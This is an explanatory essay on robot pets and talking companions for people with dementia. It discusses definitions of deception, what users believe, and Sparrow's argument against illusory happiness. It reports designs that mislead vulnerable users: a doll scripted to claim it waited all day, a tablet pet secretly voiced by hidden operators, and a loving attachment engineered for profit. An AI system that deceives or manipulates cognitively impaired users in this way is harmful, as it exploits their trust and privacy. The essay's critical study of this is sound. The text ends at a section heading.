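# Deception and Paternalism by Care and Companion Robots for People with Dementia

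## Robot pets and companions in dementia care

A companion robot is a machine built mainly to keep someone company. Some talk, while others, called robot pets, are shaped like animals and respond to touch or sound. The most studied robot pet is Paro, a furry robotic seal pup from Japan. Since the 2000s, care homes, families and public agencies have been giving companion robots to people with dementia, hoping to calm them, cheer them up or make them less lonely. The practice is controversial because some of these people think the robot is a living animal or believe that it cares about them, and because someone else has usually decided that they should have it.

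### What dementia does, and what drugs can do about it

Dementia is a lasting decline in mental abilities that is serious enough to disrupt everyday life. Several brain diseases cause it, most often Alzheimer's disease, and it generally worsens over years. *Evaluation of Personas and Daily Activity Maps to Inform Clinical Care* (2026) reports that over 55 million people worldwide live with dementia and gives a projection of 153 million by 2050.

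In Alzheimer's disease, memory for recent events usually fails early, while memories from decades ago often last longer. A woman may forget her lunch but still describe the cat she had when she was forty. She may also fail to recognise an object she sees clearly, or mistake it for something else. Her judgement can decline too, making it harder to weigh evidence, notice that two beliefs conflict and see where a choice will lead. These losses compound one another. Someone without dementia who briefly mistakes a robotic cat for a real one will notice that it never walks or eats, conclude that it is a machine, and remember the conclusion. A person with dementia may miss the clues, notice them but conclude nothing, or realise that the cat is a machine and forget ten minutes later.

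It is hard to find out what a person with dementia believes about a robot pet. In *The Woman with the Dog*, a study of a Danish nursing home, Felding, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out that many people in the later stages lose words and can no longer tell a connected story. Standard tests help only a little. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, gave residents of Japanese group homes the Mini-Mental State Examination. It scores a person out of 30 on orientation, registering new information, attention and calculation, recall, and language, and a score of 23 or less suggests dementia. It does not measure whether the person can distinguish an animal from a good imitation.

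Dementia can also cause agitation, the symptom that robot pets most often target. Agitation covers restlessness, distress and verbal or physical aggression, and the Alzheimer's Association (2026) ranks it among the hardest symptoms to manage. The United States had no approved drug for agitation in Alzheimer's dementia until 2023, when the national regulator, the FDA, approved the antipsychotic brexpiprazole. Meglio (2026) notes in *FDA Approves AXS-05 as New Treatment for Alzheimer Disease Agitation* that brexpiprazole's label carries a boxed warning about deaths among elderly people with dementia-related psychosis. In April 2026 the FDA approved a second drug, Auvelity, which is not an antipsychotic, based on two randomised trials. In one, five weeks of treatment reduced agitation more than a placebo did. In the other, patients who had responded to the drug relapsed later if they stayed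 on it. Its side effects include dizziness and drowsiness, and it can cause seizures. Both drugs carry risks for frail people, so a care home may understandably prefer to try a robot pet first.

No pill treats loneliness. Koh, Ang and Casey (2021), in *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, a review of nine publications, describe people with dementia as especially prone to isolation, which can bring on depression, weaken resistance to infection and speed up cognitive decline. Moving into a care home does not necessarily end that isolation. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* reports that at least half of the residents of Australian care homes have dementia, that they have fewer chances for meaningful activity, and that most homes do not let them keep pets. Visiting therapy animals are a partial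 answer, but unlike robot pets, they can injure people, set off allergies or refuse to cooperate, which Krasniansky, in *Exploring Elder Care Robotics*, says can agitate patients further.

### How the devices work

Takanori Shibata began developing the robot seal Paro at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology in 1993. The eighth generation went on sale in Japan in 2005, and the US regulator certified Paro as a medical device in 2009, according to JAXA (2019), the Japanese space agency. JAXA has an interest because Paro's developers have proposed it as company for astronauts. Paro is 57 centimetres long and cannot crawl. It weighs about two and a half kilograms, roughly as much as a small baby.

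The robot seal Paro has touch sensors under its artificial fur that distinguish stroking from hitting. Other sensors register light, sound, temperature and whether someone is holding the seal upright or has left it on its back. In response, motors move the flippers, head and eyelids, and a speaker plays seal cries. According to a brochure from its distributor, PARO Robots, Paro also adjusts to its user by tending to repeat movements that are followed by a stroke and avoid those followed by a blow. It can come to respond to a new name, much as it responds to other repeated sounds. Inoue and colleagues write that its gestures and cries towards the user become more affectionate over time. This looks like growing fondness to the person holding it, but only the likelihood of certain movements has changed.

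The makers can also directly adjust the feelings the robots appear to have. Older Paros moved as if displeased when someone slapped them. In 2013 the company released a version that did this less and responded more often with accepting gestures. The Japan Times' *Paro's therapeutic value improved* (2013) lists this change among improvements based on users' opinions.

Paro's designers modelled the robot on a seal because they reasoned that few people have ever handled one, so few would have firm expectations for the robot to disappoint. In a study that Koh and colleagues cite, roboticists picked Paro as their favourite design, but none of the older adults did. Most of the older adults preferred the Joy for All cat and dog.

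The robot cat and dog date from 2016 and are much simpler machines. Touch and light sensors trigger a small set of responses. The cat purrs and meows, the dog barks, the mechanism can imitate a heartbeat, and the head, upper body, tail and paws make a few movements. Neither robot walks. A switch sets the robot to on, off or mute, and nobody can program it to do anything else. The robots seem realistic mostly because of their familiar shape and the timing of their responses, such as a purr that starts when someone strokes the cat's back.

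Sony's Aibo is a more ambitious robot dog. Sony launched it in 1999 and sold more than 150,000 of the early models before stopping production in 2006. According to CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy aibo* (2026), the current model, from 2018, is about 30 centimetres long, has expressive eyes, a camera in its nose and a connection to online services, and sold 20,000 units in its first six months. Researchers have tried Aibo in care homes, but Sony sells it to the general public, and its future in care homes looks uncertain. In June 2026 the company announced that it would end sales in Japan when stocks ran out. It will keep selling the dog in the United States, according to Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026).

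ElliQ, a talking companion from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small table lamp with a swivelling head, next to a touch screen. It acts without waiting for a command. It can light up and speak when its user enters the room, suggest stretching, remind them to take medicine or place a video call to a relative. It also stores details about the user to bring up later. In *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has had an ElliQ for about four years, says "it's like you have somebody living with you", though he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone.

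Talking dolls have become popular in South Korea. The best known, Hyodol, is soft and looks like a small child, with touch sensors in its head, ears and hands. It talks using ChatGPT and scripts that Kim Ji-hee, the head of the company, wrote after interviewing older people. In one script, the doll greets a user who comes home by saying, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." Kim deliberately made the doll seem dependent, so it asks its owner to pat its head, hold its hand or share a snack, although it cannot eat. She told the news agency AFP that many older Koreans spent their lives providing for a family and feel empty once nobody needs them (*South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness*, Malay Mail, 2026).

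A robot's ability to talk matters ethically because it lets the robot state falsehoods, whereas a robotic cat that purrs can only give a false impression. A doll that says "I waited for you all day" is stating a falsehood if waiting requires more than sitting on a shelf. Intuition Robotics advertises that ElliQ "expresses compassion and empathy", which leaves open whether ElliQ has any compassion.

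### Who buys them, and how many are in use

Robot pet prices differ by a factor of about fifty. Koh and colleagues list Paro at roughly $6,000 and Aibo at $3,000, compared with $110 to $130 for a Joy for All pet in November 2020. The gap was narrower in Denmark in 2023, where Paro cost about $7,070 and the Joy for All dog $360. Price affects whether people share a robot or have their own. In care homes that own a Paro, residents usually share it. In a study by Inoue and colleagues, staff put one on a day-room table for every four or five participants and took it away after an hour. A Joy for All cat is cheap enough to belong to one person, who can name it and keep it on their lap all day.

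ElliQ is sold by subscription. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports prices starting at $40 a month, plus a $250 initial fee, while AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* gives a price of $60 a month. Many users pay nothing because state agencies for older people in New York, Florida, Michigan and elsewhere provide the device. In March 2026, Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* reported that Washington State's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people on low incomes, had begun to cover it.

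Public money also pays for many of the robot pets. Herndon's *Paws-itive Companions* reports that New York's Office for the Aging started distributing Joy for All animals in 2018 and had given out more than 31,000 by July 2024, and that over 20 other states have copied the scheme. Nursing homes and private health insurers also buy them. In South Korea, local governments run most companion robot programmes and the health ministry is preparing a national one, according to Inquirer's *Can AI robots replace family?*.

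The Joy for All pets, the cheapest of these devices, have by far the largest reported count. Their maker, Ageless Innovation (2026), announced in May 2026 that "adoptions", its word for pets that have found an owner, had passed 750,000 during 2025. The latest available figure for Paro, from 2019, is more than 6,000 in over 30 countries. Hyodol's maker says that around 14,500 of its dolls are in use in South Korea, and ElliQ has thousands of users. The companies or people close to them supplied all of these numbers, without separating people with dementia from other users. The talking devices go mainly to older people who live alone, but there are exceptions. In November 2023 a dementia centre in the Korean city of Gumi began lending Hyodol to 14 people with mild dementia, and in September 2026 Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026) described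 French hospitals and care homes testing conversational robots.

Sales are also a poor measure of use, so a figure like 750,000 is best read as an upper limit on the number of robots in use. More than 400 Danish nursing homes bought Paro in the late 2000s, and most of those seals reportedly now go unused. When Felding arrived at one such home in 2021 to study its robots, she could not find any. One Paro had been through a washing machine and no longer worked, the other was in a locked office and would not turn on, and staff eventually found the robot cats and dogs in residents' closets and an attic storeroom. After 11 days of fieldwork without robots, she began carrying them round herself.

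### A resident and her cat

Three terms recur in the debate over these robots. Autonomy is a person's capacity to run their own life by their own values, and their claim to do so. Paternalism is acting for someone's good without their consent or against their wishes. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for them, though people disagree about whether that depends only on how the person feels.

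An invented case will help to test the arguments. Joan is 84, has moderate Alzheimer's disease and lives in a care home. Most afternoons she paces the corridor, tries the front door and shouts at the staff who steer her away from it. Her son buys her a robotic cat. She strokes it on her lap until it purrs, and calls it Monty, after a cat of hers that died eleven years ago. While she holds it she does not pace. Now and then she turns it over and remarks that it is heavy for a toy, but by teatime she is calling it Monty again. Nobody asked Joan whether she wanted a robot, and she never expressed a view on the subject before she fell ill. One evening she asks a care worker whether anyone has fed Monty.

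Real conversations come very close to this. In the Danish home, a resident named Petra (a pseudonym) asked Felding whether the robot dog needed to pee and whether it wore a diaper. Felding replied that it needed no diaper and agreed that she took it outside in time. Petra went on looking after the dog, asked if it had fallen asleep, and then said there must be something stiff inside "that doll". Felding and colleagues found that a robot could pass from machine to living animal within seconds in this way, so there may be no steady answer to whether Petra, or Joan, believes the animal is alive.

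It is a little clearer who decides. In the Japanese trial, family members or legal guardians signed the consent forms, and staff checked with the residents themselves when they could and left out anyone who seemed to dislike the seal. Joan's son did less, though probably no less than most sons would. He has seen that her afternoons are quieter. The care worker, who has a second or two to answer, can see that the quiet depends partly on Joan not knowing what she is holding. How much honesty, and how much of Joan's say over her own life, may the people around her sacrifice to keep her calm?

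## Whether a robot pet deceives the person who holds it

Joan's son put a robot cat on her lap. It purred and she named it, though nobody had told her it was alive. People who work with such robots disagree about whether this counts as deceiving her. One professional in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, an interview study, had seen older people with dementia mistake pet-shaped and baby-shaped robots for real animals and babies, and wondered whether to call it deception. A doctor in the same study felt that using the robots did somehow deceive people, but added that this might be a personal view.

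The disagreement is partly about what "deception" means, since the same robot cat counts as deceptive under some philosophers' definitions but not others. The rest is about facts, because most of the definitions require someone to hold a false belief, and it is hard to tell what Joan believes.

### Four definitions

The narrowest definition of deception comes from Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), who disagree with the definition, quote it in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* as "the intentional creation of false beliefs". On this view, a robot deceives only if its design intentionally misleads people into believing that it is a real human or animal. Someone who thinks a robot is fond of them, but knows it is a robot, would not count as deceived. Sorell and Draper conclude that Paro, a robot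 seal, involves no deception, since it can comfort people without anyone intending them to take it for a real seal.

There is a good reason to keep intention in the definition, since it is the obvious way to distinguish deceiving someone from merely being present when they make a mistake. If a man mistakes a coat on a hook for a burglar, neither the coat nor the person who hung it up has deceived him.

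For Sharkey and Sharkey, two computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, a robot deceives if its appearance and programmed behaviour create the illusion that it is sentient, or that it understands, cares about or loves someone, whatever its makers intended. This definition drops the intention condition and also requires a less extensive false belief, so believing that Paro loves you is enough. They accept that Paro's makers only wanted a soothing object that would remind people of a pet, but they still call the result a deception.

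They support this with cases where people already speak of deception although nobody meant to deceive. Two are animals whose appearance evolved without any intent. The black form of the peppered moth escapes birds in polluted areas because they fail to see it. The viceroy butterfly is good to eat, but birds leave it alone because it has the markings of the inedible monarch. Their human example is doll therapy, in which carers give baby dolls to people with dementia. The manufacturers designed the dolls as toys for children, but many people with dementia come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it, and will even give up their own bed so that it can sleep well.

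The animal examples prove a bit less than Sharkey and Sharkey want. Moths have their colouring today because birds overlooked their ancestors, so it has a purpose of a sort. One definition of animal deception that Sharkey and Sharkey cite requires the false signal to benefit its sender. The doll does not meet that condition. It looks like a baby because children like dolls that look like babies, and the toy maker gains nothing when a woman of 85 tucks it up in her bed. If deception requires neither intention nor this kind of function, it is hard to see why the coat on the hook does not deceive people too. A robotic cat is closer to the moth than the doll is. Its maker presumably gave it a purr because people warm to a purring cat and are more likely to buy one.

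Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, offers a definition made for robots. A robot deceives when three things hold:

- It uses a signal, which may be a sentence, a gesture or a lifelike feature.
- The signal violates the expectations that people normally attach to it, usually by being false or misleading.
- This serves some ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to a person behind it.

Strictly, this doesn't require the signal to fool anyone. Danaher sorts deceptive signals by what they are about. In external state deception, the robot misleads someone about the outside world. For example, a diagnostic robot might misrepresent a patient's health to sell them treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot suggests that it has a capacity or feeling that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity that it has. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone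 while a hidden camera keeps recording them.

Most complaints about robot pets concern the robots' apparent feelings. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, a prominent critic, holds that "simulated love is never love". Danaher claims that apparent feelings usually do not deceive anyone. Nobody can look directly into another person's mind, so a woman who wonders whether her partner loves her has to judge by the partner's behaviour. Biology does not override that evidence. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue yet behave like everyone else, and nobody concludes that their feelings are fake. If a robot consistently did everything that a caring companion does, Danaher argues, people should treat its care as genuine. He calls this ethical behaviourism, and means it as a claim about evidence, not about what minds consist of. On this view, a robot that shows only some signs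 of affection has incomplete rather than false affection, though one whose signs contradict one another may be a false friend.

This view faces a difficulty because people have evidence about today's robot pets besides the robots' behaviour. Engineers know why Paro seems to grow fonder of its user, and the explanation doesn't involve fondness. Danaher would have to say that this knowledge counts for less than the behaviour it explains.

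Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, prefers not to start from the word "deception". The paper criticizes a comparison between interface design and stage magic that the software designer Bruce Tognazzini made in 1993. Tognazzini held that a magician works in one reality, full of sleights of hand, while the audience sees another, and that this is honest as long as everybody knows it is a show. Coeckelbergh objects to this division between a real world and an illusory one. Users take an active part by talking to a robot, naming it and deciding what it is up to, so the designer, the machine and the user create the performance together. Coeckelbergh would therefore ask what is happening between this person and this robot, and whether the story they are acting out is a good one with good consequences. Designers are responsible for the stories their machines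 make possible, and users share that responsibility because they help to write them. Coeckelbergh asks whether it is good for elderly people with limited cognitive abilities to take part in such a performance of care, but does not answer.

### Four cases

The accounts come apart when applied to particular objects. The last row concerns an on-screen pet whose words come from hidden human operators.

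| | Sorell and Draper | Sharkey and Sharkey | Danaher | Coeckelbergh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paro | No deception | Deception of anyone who thinks that it feels or cares | Usually no deception | A joint performance, good or bad |
| Baby doll that someone takes for a baby | None by the toy maker | Deception | Outside the definition, because a doll is not a robot | The person plays a parent |
| Joan's robotic cat | Depends on what people around her intend | Deception while she takes it for a living cat | Usually no deception | Joan writes much of the story, perhaps without knowing it |
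| On-screen pet with hidden operators | Intended, but the wrong kind of false belief | Deception of anyone who misunderstands what it is | Hidden state deception | The performers do not know the same things |

The argument over Paro is mostly about which false beliefs count as deception. Suppose a man knows that Paro is a machine but still thinks it is fond of him. Sharkey and Sharkey consider this deception, while Sorell and Draper do not. Danaher would ask whether the rest of the seal's behaviour fits with that apparent fondness. It fits poorly, because Paro coos for anyone who strokes it, and the same behaviour in a person would count against their sincerity.

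Whether the doll deceives someone depends a lot on what the carers do. Wang, Perugia and colleagues' (2025) review, *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, describes an experiment with Hiro, a soft robot that babbles and cries like a baby. A member of staff and an experimenter carried it into each participant's room and treated it like a human baby. If a participant believed them, the two of them deceived that participant intentionally, even if the toy's maker meant no deception. Sorell and Draper's test, at least as their critics report it, covers only misleading design and so would exclude this case, although their broader phrase about creating false beliefs would include it.

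It is harder to say whether Joan's son is deceiving her. He bought the cat to calm her, and he knows that she calls it Monty. Suppose that he has never corrected her. We could test whether he intends her false belief by asking how he would feel if she knew that the cat was a toy but stroked it just as happily. He would probably be delighted, in which case her belief is a side effect that he foresees and tolerates. If he had picked a tabby because Monty was a tabby, hoping that she would not notice the difference, he would be deceiving her on almost anyone's definition. A family can also drift from tolerating a false belief towards intending it. Even if the son bought the cat innocently in March, the gift looks less innocent in June, once he has heard her ask who is feeding it.

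On Sharkey and Sharkey's account, the son's motives make no difference to whether Joan is deceived, and she can be deceived at one moment and not at another. She is deceived when she calls the cat Monty at teatime, but not when she remarks that it is heavy for a toy. When they turn to blame, though, they argue that developers and sellers share responsibility for a harmful deception they should have foreseen, even if they did not intend it. The same reasoning seems to apply to care homes and to families, including Joan's son.

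Danaher's account fits Joan's case least well. He points out that painted eyes should not convince anyone that a robot can see, because a closer look at its behaviour would show that it cannot. But dementia makes it hard for Joan to look that closely or to remember what she saw. The robot purrs, but it gives no signal that it is Monty; that belief comes from Joan's memory.

Coeckelbergh is better than the others on this point because the performance approach shows how much of Monty is Joan's own work, but the approach is less convincing about responsibility. Coeckelbergh writes that people generally know and accept that there is trickery. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that this is true of an audience with a reasonable knowledge of robotics, but less likely among young children or older people with cognitive limitations. It may be fair to give someone playing a computer game a share of the responsibility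 for what they get drawn into, but it seems harsh to do the same to Joan.

Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues investigated the on-screen pet, a commercial product, in the United States in 2018 and 2019 (*Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults*, 2020). A tablet displayed a dog or cat that users could talk to day and night. Technicians in Latin America and the Philippines watched and listened to the user through the tablet and typed replies, which the tablet spoke in the pet's voice. They worked in shifts and could read a summary of earlier events, so that the pet seemed the same whoever was typing. It gave reminders about medicine, showed family photographs, sent floating hearts across the screen and said "I love you". Users could put the pet to sleep, but its sensors might still switch on now and then to check on them.

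The company did disclose some of this. The pet introduced itself as an avatar "powered by a team of professionals", and the tablet had a sticker stating that it streamed sound and video for monitoring. When Portacolone raised this at a public seminar, the developer replied that the disclosure was vague "slightly on purpose" and that carers could decide how to explain the rest. A worker at a health organisation that used the tablets told her that staff "dumb down" the technology for patients, and wondered whether it matters to a cognitively impaired person if they are talking to a human or a computer. One user, a widower who had worked in technology, named his dog Pony and grew extremely close to it. Neither his daughter nor the developer had a legal duty to tell him about the technicians, and reportedly nobody did.

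Portacolone and colleagues identify three ways the tablet can deceive its user. The user may never have learned that humans control the pet, or may have forgotten. The pet says it loves the user, though a machine cannot feel love and a stranger typed the words. And the user may think they are dealing with a real pet. The researchers have doubts about the third, because some users may choose to blur the line between real and fake, much as people enjoy Mickey Mouse.

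The tablet seems the plainest deception of the four, but it doesn't meet the requirement that someone take a machine for a living creature. The user's more important mistake is the opposite one, not realizing that a person is behind the machine. Someone may know that there is no dog in the tablet and still not know that a stranger can see their living room. This closely fits Danaher's idea of hidden state deception. It also fits his Cyrano de Bergerac question, which is about whose motives the signals serve. He named it after the play in which a woman falls in love with one man through letters that another has written. The answer is fairly dull for a purring cat that has no connection to anyone, but for the tablet it can involve the user's privacy and money.

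Whether Joan has a false belief because of the cat is a separate question from whether somebody has wronged her. Sharkey and Sharkey are the better guides to the first question, because she is equally mistaken whatever anyone intended. (Whether being mistaken is bad for her if she is happy is a further question.) Whether somebody has wronged her depends partly on what the people around her intended, as Sorell and Draper hold, but also on what they knew and let happen.

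### What people with dementia take the robots to be

To find evidence of what people with dementia believe, Wang and colleagues searched six databases for studies from the previous ten years in which people with dementia met a social robot in person. They found 991 records, then removed duplicates, papers about other technologies or other users, papers that did not describe how people reacted, and a few of poor quality. The remaining 26 studies covered 558 participants and 21 robots, including Paro, the Joy for All cat and dog, and several talking humanoids. The researchers coded every passage about what participants said or did and grouped the passages into themes.

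Several of the studies suggest that people in the later stages of dementia are easier to mislead, but few participants are known to have been in those stages. Only 14 studies reported how severe their participants' dementia was, and in those, 93 people had mild dementia, 49 moderate and 22 severe. A helper was present in 20 of the 22 studies that mention whether there was one, so what participants said about the robot may partly reflect what the helper had said.

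Wang and colleagues sort the robots' design cues into four kinds. Some imitate bodily signs of life, such as the heartbeat in the Joy for All pets or the slight swaying that makes the small humanoid Nao seem to breathe. Some suggest intentions, such as the robotic cat rolling onto its back as if inviting a game. Others copy a familiar being, with a seal's flippers, a woman's voice or a baby's cry. The fourth kind, which includes clumsy movement, hard plastic and a toy-like look, can remind people that the robot is a machine.

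They also found six patterns in how people responded:

- *Biological traits.* One resident thought that an unresponsive robot dog was dead, "poor old sod".
- *Social categories.* People gave robots a sex or an age. One guessed that the humanoid Pepper was eleven or twelve.
- *Mental capacities.* People heard worry in the robotic cat and then, when it purred, calm.
- *Social roles.* The robot became a pet, a child or, for one man who fetched books to discuss with it, a student.
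- *Empathy and caretaking.* When Hiro cried, a participant with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy.
- *A shifting view of what the robot is.* The same person could treat it as a machine and as a living thing.

Most of this proves little about belief. People without dementia grow attached to robot vacuum cleaners, and nobody supposes that they think the vacuum cleaner is an animal. Wang and colleagues make the same point. Many users know that they have a machine and set the fact aside because they enjoy doing so, as people do at the theatre. Critics call this a willing suspension of disbelief, and *Embodied Conversational Agents* (2023), a paper on talking characters that takes users with dementia as its example, argues that standard measures of trust do not account for it. In an Australian study, people with mild dementia knew that Paro was a robot and chose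 to treat it as a real seal, and someone who can make that choice has not been deceived.

Some people with dementia change their minds about whether a robot pet is real, which shows that they do lose track. One participant with severe dementia took a robotic cat for a machine on some days and for a real cat on others, depending partly on whether it purred and seemed to breathe. Carers in a Swedish study said that most residents understood that the robotic cats and dogs were not real, but that their view often changed when a robot moved. Other people held both views at once. One remarked that the poor cat had two broken legs and then added, "Good job it's not real!" A hospital patient scratching Paro's tummy said that its batteries were in there and that it was not dead yet.

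Helpers sometimes encouraged the illusion too. Only seven of the studies report how the robot was introduced. In four of them, helpers said clearly that it was a robot, in two they left the matter open, and in the Hiro study they behaved as if it were a baby. During the sessions, helpers kept up the illusion in five of the 13 studies that describe their behaviour. Staff told Max, a hospital patient, that Paro was a robot with sensors in its whiskers, but also that it seemed to like him. He once asked the robot seal whether it did, watched it coo and look at him, and announced, "Yes, you like me." If he believed this, the staff had encouraged him to. None of the 26 studies reports telling participants afterwards what they had been playing with.

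Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they reviewed cannot show which cues mislead people, and they call their own links between cues and responses mostly hypotheses. A robotic cat has fur, a lap-sized body, a purr and a moving head, and someone who believes it is real may be responding to any of these or to the combination. An experiment that changed one cue at a time would help, and a simple version would need only the mute switch on a Joy for All cat. Shape may matter less than one would expect. One resident called herself "Mama" when talking to Sanne, a hard plastic robot that drives around the floor and that staff introduced sometimes as a floor cleaner and sometimes as a cat. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* reports a similar point from Robillard and colleagues, that preventing deception in dementia may take more than controlling a device's form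 because people read intentions into all kinds of machines.

The studies mostly lack the participants' own accounts and rely on what researchers and carers saw. An observer who watches a woman rock a robot like a baby cannot easily tell whether she is mistaken, pretending or just enjoying the weight. It seems safe to say that some people with dementia sometimes take a robot pet for a living animal, but the studies do not show how many do, or for how much of the time.

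### Aliefs

Behaviour is a poor guide to belief in healthy people as well. Visitors who step onto the glass walkway above the Grand Canyon may tremble even though they know it will hold. The philosopher Tamar Gendler, who uses this example, coined the word "alief" for the state that makes them tremble. An alief is an automatic response to how something appears, and it brings a feeling and an urge to act. Learning that a belief is false is a reason to give it up, but aliefs are not held to this standard, so visitors can keep trembling after reading evidence that the walkway is safe.

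Some philosophers have used this idea to answer Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2002 that an imaginary relationship with a robot animal involves deceiving oneself about what it is. They note that even people who understand how robots work often treat robot pets as though they had feelings. Sparrow's argument seems to require that these people hold contradictory beliefs, that the pet is a machine and that it is a creature with feelings. The philosophers suggest instead that these people hold only the first belief, along with an alief that conflicts with it. If so, they have no false belief and are not deceived under any definition of deception that requires one. The philosophers accept that aliefs carry risks of their own.

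This works well for the quickest reactions, such as cooing at a robot seal or smiling when a robot dog barks. Hanne, a resident of the Danish nursing home that Felding and colleagues studied, at first seems to be an example. She was allergic to cats. Felding offered her a robotic cat and explained that it was mechanical. Hanne asked, "It is not a real cat, is it?", was told it was not, and eventually agreed to hold it. As soon as she did, she yelled that it itched.

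Felding and colleagues think that Hanne knew the cat was not real but still experienced it as a real cat that set off her allergy, which is roughly the effect an alief would have. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because when Felding mentioned the batteries, Hanne laughed and said, "Don't try to fool me!" She may have been joking, or she may not have believed there were batteries. Felding could not say afterwards whether the cat had become real to Hanne again once it was in her lap. The synthetic fur may also have made Hanne itch, whether or not she experienced the cat as real.

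Other behaviour is harder to explain with aliefs. An alief is a response to what someone is seeing, hearing or touching, and it doesn't involve planning or reasoning. When Joan asks in the evening whether anyone has fed Monty, she is reasoning from what cats need to what somebody should have done. A person who gives up their bed for a doll has thought ahead to the night. A resident in the Swedish study asked whether the robotic cat had hurt itself, because over some time she had never seen it jump or walk. Unless these people are pretending, they believe something false.

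One day in the Danish home, Petra and another resident, Annette, were stroking the robot dog and laughing at its barks when Annette asked whether its batteries needed changing. Petra's face fell, and Felding, who had only her expression to go on, had the impression that her joy in the dog disappeared for a moment. An alief should have survived the remark, much as people still tremble despite the engineers' report. Petra's pleasure seems to have depended on something else. She may have believed that the dog was alive, or she may have been playing a game of pretend that Annette interrupted.

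### Automatic and deliberate thinking

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation that allows for more false beliefs. It draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes two types of thinking. Type 1 is fast and unconscious, and relies on surface cues and familiar patterns. Type 2 is slow and deliberate, and can check and overrule a first impression. A furry thing that purrs when stroked gives almost anyone a first impression of a cat, and most people correct that impression so quickly that they hardly notice it. Wang and colleagues suggest that in dementia the balance between the two types may vary with the situation. When Type 2 thinking does not check the first impression, the person is left believing that the robot is a cat.

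They use this to distinguish harmless play from problematic deception. If a person knows what the robot is and plays along, their disbelief is under their control. But someone who responds to the robot without any deliberate thought has entered the game without knowing that there is one. They argue that, in this second case, someone should examine the expected therapeutic benefit before handing over the robot, and might still go ahead if it greatly exceeded the ethical risks. They leave open who should decide.

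The account explains shifting views better than the alief account does. On the alief account, Petra's belief could stay the same while her feelings came and went. But Petra went from asking about a diaper to asking what was stiff inside "that doll", and it sounds as though her belief had changed. An intermittent check would produce that pattern. It would also explain why movement makes people more likely to see an animal, since each bark or turn of the head creates a new first impression to correct.

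Wang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing for the woman who thought that the cat had hurt itself. She noticed something that should have shown her it was a machine, but concluded from it that the cat was injured. She was thinking deliberately about evidence, and this strengthened her mistake. Wang and colleagues allow for this, because they say that deliberate thinking can rationalise a first impression as well as check it. But then a shortage of deliberate thinking cannot be the whole explanation. The woman was able to reason, but she never questioned her premise that the thing was a cat. A theory in which deliberate thinking may either correct or defend an impression can also explain almost any behaviour after the event, and the reviewers are applying it to studies that other people designed for other purposes.

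A simple test could help distinguish the two explanations. While Joan is fussing over the cat, a carer could ask her what it is, without seeming to correct her. She should say that it is a toy and carry on fussing if an alief is at work, but say that it is a cat, or Monty, if a first impression has gone unchecked. One answer would be weak evidence, because she might answer differently an hour later, and the question itself might prompt her to check. The way a carer asks can also influence the answer. When a woman with dementia in a Japanese study from the review asked whether Paro was a seal, her son or daughter asked where she thought it had come from. She wondered whether it was "maybe somewhere cold", which is a sensible answer if one already assumes that Paro came from somewhere seals live.

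## Whether happiness resting on an illusion is good for a person

Suppose that at teatime Joan really does believe that Monty, her dead cat, is purring on her lap, and that she is happier than she has been all day. Her happiness might still not settle whether the illusion is good for her. In the best-known argument for this view, *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) argued that giving lonely old people robot pets as companions is misguided and unethical. He was writing mainly about the early models of Aibo, which promotional material credited with "real emotions and instincts".

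### Sparrow's argument

The argument runs in five steps:

1. *Robots have no experiences.* A robot dog can imitate joy, but it feels nothing, and Sparrow expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future.
2. *The main benefits of a pet depend on its having experiences.* People can therefore get these benefits from a robot only by taking it, consciously or not, for something that feels.
3. *Feelings aimed at the wrong kind of object add nothing to a life.* They may even make it worse.
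4. *People owe it to themselves to see the world accurately.* Sparrow calls this a weak duty.
5. *Designers who intend or foresee the delusion do wrong.*

The second step relies on an account of what real pets give their owners. Stroking an animal relaxes people and can lower their blood pressure, and looking after one makes them feel wanted. But Sparrow thinks the deeper benefits are like those of human friendship. A dog can share a walk with its owner because it experiences the walk too. It can be loyal or brave, and its owner can be kind to it. On this view, people can't be kind to a robot, just as they can't be generous to a tree.

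Sparrow grants that robots may one day arouse all the same feelings as real animals, but he denies that this would make the feelings worth having, because people value such feelings for the relationships they belong to. He compares them to romantic love for an animal, which nobody thinks improves the lover's life, however strong it is. In his view, a robot warrants only the emotions that would suit a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee. He considers anything more to be sentimentality, which roughly means misrepresenting the world to enjoy a feeling about it, and calls it "morally deplorable".

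He judges the people who have these feelings less harshly than that phrase suggests. He says some self-deception is useful, since people with an inflated view of their abilities often perform better. The duty to see accurately applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship, and even then he thinks "unethical" may be too dramatic a word for their mistake. He reserves the word for designers who copy animal behaviour so that people will become attached. He leaves open whether any actual designers intended this, but adds that selling a robot may be wrong if they could foresee the attachment.

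Sparrow does not object to robots as entertainment. In his view, a family may give an ageing relative a robot dog just as it might give them a television, a video game or a spinning top. But if the relative starts to treat the robot as a real pet, the family has done them a disservice, and it has wronged them if it hoped, intended or foresaw that this would happen.

### The grandparents in the machine

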